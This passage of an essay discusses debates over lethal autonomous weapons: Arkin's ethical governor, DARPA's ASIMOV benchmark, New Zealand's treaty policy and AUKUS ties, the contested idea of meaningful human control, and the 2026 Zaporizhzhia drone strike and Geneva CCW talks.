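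Arkin argues that robots could break the laws of war less often than people do, though he does not claim they will be perfect. In his account, a robot would not act out of revenge for a dead friend. Because it does not have to protect itself, it can let a suspicious figure come closer where a frightened soldier would shoot. It can combine information from more sensors than a person can follow, and its recordings might deter the soldiers around it from committing crimes. If it makes a mistake, engineers can correct the fault in every copy, which nobody can do with an army of people. Arkin has also supported a moratorium on using such weapons until they can follow the laws of war better than people do.

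The rapid progress of AI since 2009 has made his forecast more plausible. An objection to autonomous weapons that depends on the software continuing to perform poorly will probably fail.

In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) question whether the absence of emotion is much of a safeguard, pointing out that many of history's worst atrocities were methodical. Those atrocities involved hatred, but they also required people who would calmly carry out a procedure. Emotion can also stop a killing, as it presumably did with the girl and her goats. But a few stories of mercy are not enough evidence that soldiers' feelings save more civilians than they kill, so Arkin could be right about the balance.

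### What a reply would need

A reply in keeping with Moses's earlier work would accept that the robots might obey the law better than soldiers do, but dispute the conclusions drawn from this. Moses argued in 2020 that states use the laws of war to defend their own killing as lawful. A governor would make this defence easier because it would produce a record of compliance for every shot. As in the worry about humane war, a government could then answer questions about why it is fighting with evidence of how carefully it fights.

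An obvious objection is that soldiers do not choose the enemy either. Politicians do, so replacing soldiers with robots seems to change nothing about who decides. To answer this, Moses and Ford would need to show that human armies restrain the choice in a way that robots would not. Human armies arguably do, since soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, or desert in such numbers that a war cannot go on. Arkin's governor could block an order to shoot prisoners, but it could not keep a robot out of an unjust war, because none of its rules concern whether the war is just. A government with enough such robots would need the consent of fewer people to wage war.

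How much this matters depends on how often soldiers refuse, and they usually do not. Armies have fought many unjust wars without serious mutinies. The lost restraint is real but was never reliable, so someone who expects Arkin's robots to spare thousands of civilians could reasonably accept the loss. Moses could also reject the comparison, since a pacifist need not agree that the only alternatives are a war with robots and a war without them. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* takes this position when it asks whether people should use AI to abolish war instead of building "ethical" robot soldiers, though it concedes that Ukraine's supporters would probably welcome the robots.

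The objection is a stronger argument against calling the machine "ethical" than against the machine itself. "Law-abiding" would describe Arkin's proposal more accurately, without suggesting that the war itself was right.

### ASIMOV

DARPA's more recent programme, ASIMOV, is about measuring ethics and does not itself install a governor in a weapon. The name stands for Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values and honours the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose first law of robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being. The work was just beginning when The New Republic reported on it, shortly before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. DARPA had asked for $5 million for 2024 and $22 million for 2025.

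The teams are to build simulated environments that can generate many versions of a military scenario, of increasing ethical difficulty, to create a benchmark for judging future autonomous systems. The standard is the Pentagon's own principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. DARPA also wants to know how a system performs when its initial assumptions turn out to be false.

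DARPA divided the money into small awards, and the winners included the arms manufacturers RTX and Lockheed Martin. A philosopher from a rejected team compared this to a headline in the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. Peter Asaro, a philosopher and long-standing opponent of autonomous weapons, was less surprised. Asked whether it was worrying that contractors might set the ethical terms for their own weapons, he said, "they do anyway." DARPA often pays several teams to work on one problem, so the small awards are weak evidence for what The New Republic took them to hint, that the agency thinks the research may be a dead end. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at the agency, said it would be useful to show "whether or not we can or can't" capture ethics with a computer.

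Peggy Wu, a research scientist at RTX, told the magazine that for her team doubt is "more like probability". Probability is a reasonable way to handle some of the doubts in Scharre's story. A system could put the chance that the girl was a scout at 80%, and a benchmark could test whether such estimates were accurate. Jeremy Davis, a philosopher who also applied for the contract, was more worried that people were ignoring how armies use such data as evidence, and imagined a soldier explaining a killing with "the computer told me to". A benchmark could detect bad data about the girl, but none of the five principles concerns whether the people she was scouting for should have been the enemy.

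## New Zealand, the campaigners and the case for a treaty

Campaigners have wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2013. A treaty would bind every state that joined it, whereas an ethical governor or a DARPA benchmark leaves the rules to whoever builds or buys the weapon. Moses writes most directly about the campaign in his work on New Zealand, a small country with a reputation for supporting disarmament and close military ties to states developing the weapons.

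### Why New Zealand held back

In August 2021 Phil Twyford, New Zealand's minister for disarmament and arms control, hosted a discussion at parliament on autonomous weapons. He warned of warfare "delegated to machines" and cited a survey showing that the public widely opposed it. Campaigners were delighted, but New Zealand had not joined the 30 states that had formally called for a ban. Moses, Ford and Troath asked why in The Conversation that month.

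Human Rights Watch (2019) complained that New Zealand had been promising a policy since 2013 without producing one. At a meeting in Geneva that year, the country's diplomats had said that states could develop and use autonomous weapons if the weapons passed a legal review and their users obeyed the law.

Moses, Ford and Troath blamed "politics and economics". The political obstacle was New Zealand's military partners. The United States and Australia were investing heavily in autonomy and wanted systems that would let allied forces coordinate in battle. If New Zealand led a movement to ban those systems, its forces could be shut out of joint exercises. The United States had already suspended its alliance commitments to New Zealand after the country barred nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships in the 1980s. *What will Australia's pursuit of 'killer robots' do to the trans-Tasman alliance?*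 (Troath, 2022) pointed out that this left Australia as New Zealand's only formal ally.

The economic obstacle was that a rule broad enough to keep New Zealand's technology out of foreign weapons might also stop profitable civilian work. Local companies and universities work on computer vision, robotics and swarms, all of which another country could put into a weapon. The public was already arguing about Rocket Lab, an American-owned company that launches US military payloads from New Zealand.

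Moses, Ford and Troath thought hopes of another "anti-nuclear moment" were premature, and saw little evidence that public opinion would move the government. They wanted the government to take stock of local research, find out what its partners were likely to deploy, and talk openly with those partners and the companies. Without that, they expected New Zealand to struggle to lead. Edwina Hughes, the local coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, had proposed a domestic law in a petition. The three thought such a law might expose how weak the government's commitment was, but would meet the same opposition.

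Moses still held this view in May 2022, in a talk to the Christchurch branch of the New Zealand Institute of International Affairs (NZIIA). The notice, NZIIA's *New Zealand and the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Debate* (2022), lists two "roadblocks": managing the alliance with Australia and not wanting to prevent research and development.

### What the Cabinet decided

By then a Cabinet committee chaired by the prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, had decided on 16 November 2021 to seek a legally binding agreement. The minute, the New Zealand Cabinet's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), commits the country to pursuing a ban on systems that are "not sufficiently predictable or controllable to meet legal or ethical requirements", and controls on other autonomous weapons to ensure enough human oversight. New Zealand would also support voluntary guidelines in the meantime.

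Twyford announced the policy two weeks later. In *Government keen to play lead role in banning and regulating killer robots*, from the public broadcaster RNZ, the minister calls the prospect of delegating the decision to kill "abhorrent". Human Rights Watch (2021), which helped to found the international campaign, attributed the change to eight years of pressure from the campaign's New Zealand coalition of 11 organisations. It was therefore partly crediting its own side, and a sympathetic minister must also have helped.

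The obstacles remained, and the government accommodated them in its policy. Inside Government reported that Twyford's announcement promised to keep the technology sector free to develop AI for peaceful purposes. The Cabinet paper also allowed for working with defence partners. One reason the minute gives for having rules on autonomous weapons is "to enable the realisation of their potential military benefits". On that reasoning, a treaty would partly serve to make some autonomous weapons usable.

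### AUKUS

The next test was AUKUS, the security partnership that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced in 2021. Its first pillar is nuclear-powered submarines for Australia, and its second is shared military technology, including AI and autonomy. In 2023 New Zealand's defence minister, Andrew Little, said the country was "willing to explore" joining the second pillar.

That June, Moses and Troath replied in *AUKUS is already trialling autonomous weapons systems* that nobody had examined how this fitted the 2021 policy. The three AUKUS countries had just revealed a trial in which their AI-enabled machines operated together as a swarm and tested ways of identifying targets. Twyford had lost the disarmament post in a reshuffle, and the new minister, Nanaia Mahuta, had said nothing about autonomous weapons. Moses and Troath called the government's approach "increasingly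 murky".

A few months later the US announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap drones within two years. In RNZ's *New Zealand faces dilemma over AUKUS 'replicator' drone swarm plans* (2023), Moses said the worry about an arms race "is real" and that Australia's investment was probably the biggest concern for New Zealand. Moses wanted "more open comment" from the government on where it stood. Little answered that drones with human operators are not autonomous systems, and that New Zealand's position was "well understood". The distinction was correct but did not address Moses's question about what New Zealand's partners would be using in a few years.

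### Whether the diagnosis held

The policy outlasted both Twyford and the government that adopted it. The government reaffirmed it in 2024 under a different governing party, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's page *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. In August 2026 the ministry was still seeking binding prohibitions and regulation. New Zealand had also co-sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on the subject in 2023. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), relaying reporting by the Guardian, reports that by November 2026 New Zealand was one of seven states, with Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and Panama, leading the push for a binding treaty within a year.

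Moses, Ford and Troath were too pessimistic about whether New Zealand could lead, but more accurate about what it would do at home. The ministry's working group of officials and outside experts has paused its meetings. In early 2024 the government endorsed a voluntary US-led declaration on military AI, which it describes as a step towards binding rules. The long-range drones, satellite surveillance and data systems in its defence plans closely match the priorities of AUKUS's second pillar, according to NZIIA's *Is NZ defence and intelligence policy aligning with AUKUS*, and defence officials have held talks with all three members. None of this breaks the 2021 policy, since a surveillance drone is not an autonomous weapon, but it brings New Zealand's forces closer to partners who may soon use such weapons.

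The 2021 article did not predict that New Zealand could support a treaty and keep its alliance. A realist might say this was possible because the advocacy has done New Zealand little harm. The CCW, the UN convention under which the talks take place, works by consensus, so the United States can block a treaty there and has no need to punish a friend for supporting one. On that view, the alliance is still an obstacle, but New Zealand will face it only when there is a treaty to sign that its partners have refused.

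### What the campaign asks for

The website that carries Stop Killer Robots' *RevCon Press release Sat 21st* sums up the coalition's policy as "new international law to ensure human control over force". The coalition wants a ban on autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, a ban on those that target people, and a duty to keep human control over the rest. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reported that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for similar bans in November 2026.

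New Zealand's policy includes something like the first ban but not the second. In a 2021 statement published by Scoop, *NZ Killer Robots Policy Welcome At Critical Juncture*, the local campaign welcomed the policy but called a ban on targeting people "absolutely essential". It also wanted a national law in case the international talks failed.

New Zealand's policy lacks a ban on machines that target people, and this matters more as the technology improves. If an engineer built a machine that found enemy soldiers and almost never mistook a civilian for one, New Zealand's policy could allow it, with enough human oversight. The campaign would still forbid it, because it objects to software selecting people to kill, however accurate the software is. Ronald Arkin argues that robots might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. His argument challenges a ban on weapons that lack enough human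 oversight, but has much less force against a ban on weapons that target people.

### Control by whom, and when

The British organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and the Future of Life Institute credits Richard Moyes of Article 36 with coining it. People disagree about almost everything else to do with the phrase. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, acknowledges in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* that even the weapons have no agreed definition.

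Williams (2021), in *Locating LAWS*, describes the two usual versions of human control. A person "in the loop" approves each attack on a human target before it happens. A person "on the loop" watches the weapon work and can stop it if it seems to be going wrong. Either could be an empty formality. The engineer Mary Cummings doubts that approving a target is meaningful when the operator has to decide quickly under pressure, and would rather have people certify the weapon properly during its development. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that real control consists of setting the weapon's parameters, defining where it operates, and understanding it well enough to notice a malfunction. They found problems with all three in air and missile defence systems already in service.

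Williams instead objects that the debate relies on a particular idea of the human, modelled on a rational Western man. The people most likely to live under these weapons have had little influence on what would count as controlling them.

Governments have used the ambiguity of "human control" to their advantage. At the CCW, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia have preferred terms such as "human judgement" or "supervision", and have treated control largely as a problem that better technology can solve. Russia, Israel and India have maintained that humans are always in charge of force, so no new rules are needed. The campaign sees control as a moral requirement that follows from human dignity. All of them can say they favour human control and still disagree about most actual weapons.

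The vagueness could therefore help legitimise the weapons that campaigners want to stop. If human control becomes the accepted test, a government can adopt a loose definition of control, show that its weapon meets it, and present the weapon as responsible. Under that definition, an operator who chose an area and a type of target an hour before the strike would count as in control.

Campaigners can reply that a broad phrase brings states into a coalition, and that a treaty can then define it. The coalition-building has gone well. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that support a binding agreement. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 states declared in September 2025 that a draft text was good enough to start negotiations, and that the number had passed 70 a year later. Agreeing on a definition is harder, because the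 consensus rule requires the agreement of the states that gain most from leaving the phrase undefined.

### Moses and the campaigners

Moses has discussed these questions publicly with the campaign. The Disarmament and Security Centre's *Next Disarm Kōrero* (2021) advertised an online event on 2 June 2021 with Moses and Hughes speaking on the challenges of regulating autonomous weapons. According to the University of Canterbury, Moses and Ford spoke at a science café that evening about the politics of regulation and "contested ideas about human control". The university recorded the topics but not what anyone said.

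Moses appears to have published no critique of the campaign's rhetoric, and no study with Ford of campaign or government texts comparable to their study of tweets about robot dogs. This is a noticeable gap, since the Marsden project set out to map the whole debate. In press articles and interviews, Moses takes the campaign's aims seriously, doubts that public support is enough to achieve them, and asks the government to be open about its interests. Moses does not oppose a treaty in any of them.

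Moses has not published an argument against a treaty, but his argument about the laws of war could be extended to one. States would ban the unreliable weapons and then cite the treaty when they used the others. The Cabinet's remark about military benefits suggests that this worry is plausible. The argument would not settle the matter even for a pacifist, who could refuse to endorse any weapon and still prefer that states give some of them up. It is also weaker against a ban on targeting people, because that ban leaves no approved way for a machine to hunt them.

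### Zaporizhzhia and Geneva

On 6 July 2026 an AI-guided Russian drone killed three civilians, aged 19, 41 and 48, as they ran for shelter in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) calls this the first reported use of a lethal autonomous weapon against civilians. Autonomous drones had probably already killed soldiers near Bakhmut in 2024.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the operators had programmed the drone, which resembled a small model aeroplane, to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. It flew with no link to the operators, steering itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. It failed to clear a building and exploded near the three people.

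The immediate cause seems to have been a flying error, not a machine's decision to kill civilians, and a rocket with no software can also hit the wrong building. But the drone's autonomy removed any chance for a person to see the people running and turn the drone away. A ban on weapons that target people would not clearly have covered it, because it was looking for fuel tanks. A ban on weapons that people cannot control might have covered it, although the operators could say they had exercised control by choosing the target.

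Moffett thinks treating every fuel canister as a target was probably a war crime. Castellanos-Jankiewicz expects prosecutors would struggle, because international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, and the operators had selected only a category of object. Both may be right, in which case a crime was committed but a court could not easily convict anyone of it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants a treaty that places duties on states that field unpredictable weapons and makes the companies that build them liable.

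The CCW's 128 member states met in Geneva that November to decide whether to begin negotiating a treaty. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had asked for a finished treaty by the end of 2026. More than 100 states wanted new law, but the United States and Russia were reluctant to accept binding limits. After an all-night session, the conference agreed on 21 November to spend two years on what its president, Julien Thoni, called "the elaboration of an international instrument". Thoni explained in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and had settled on "elaborate". The decision does not settle whether the instrument will be legally binding.

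AFP reported that countries had opened a path towards an agreement, while *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, described the effort as having "run aground". Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The mandate still goes further than what the CCW had agreed before, which only required its expert group to draft elements of a possible agreement. But every state keeps its veto, and Russia and the United States have given no sign that two more years will change their minds.

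The supporters could leave the CCW and write a treaty without the states that object, as campaigners and friendly governments did with landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. New Zealand's 2021 policy allows for this, since it commits the country to working in "any other credible fora that emerge". If New Zealand joined such a treaty, its government would have to decide how its forces could fight beside allies whose weapons it had promised not to use.
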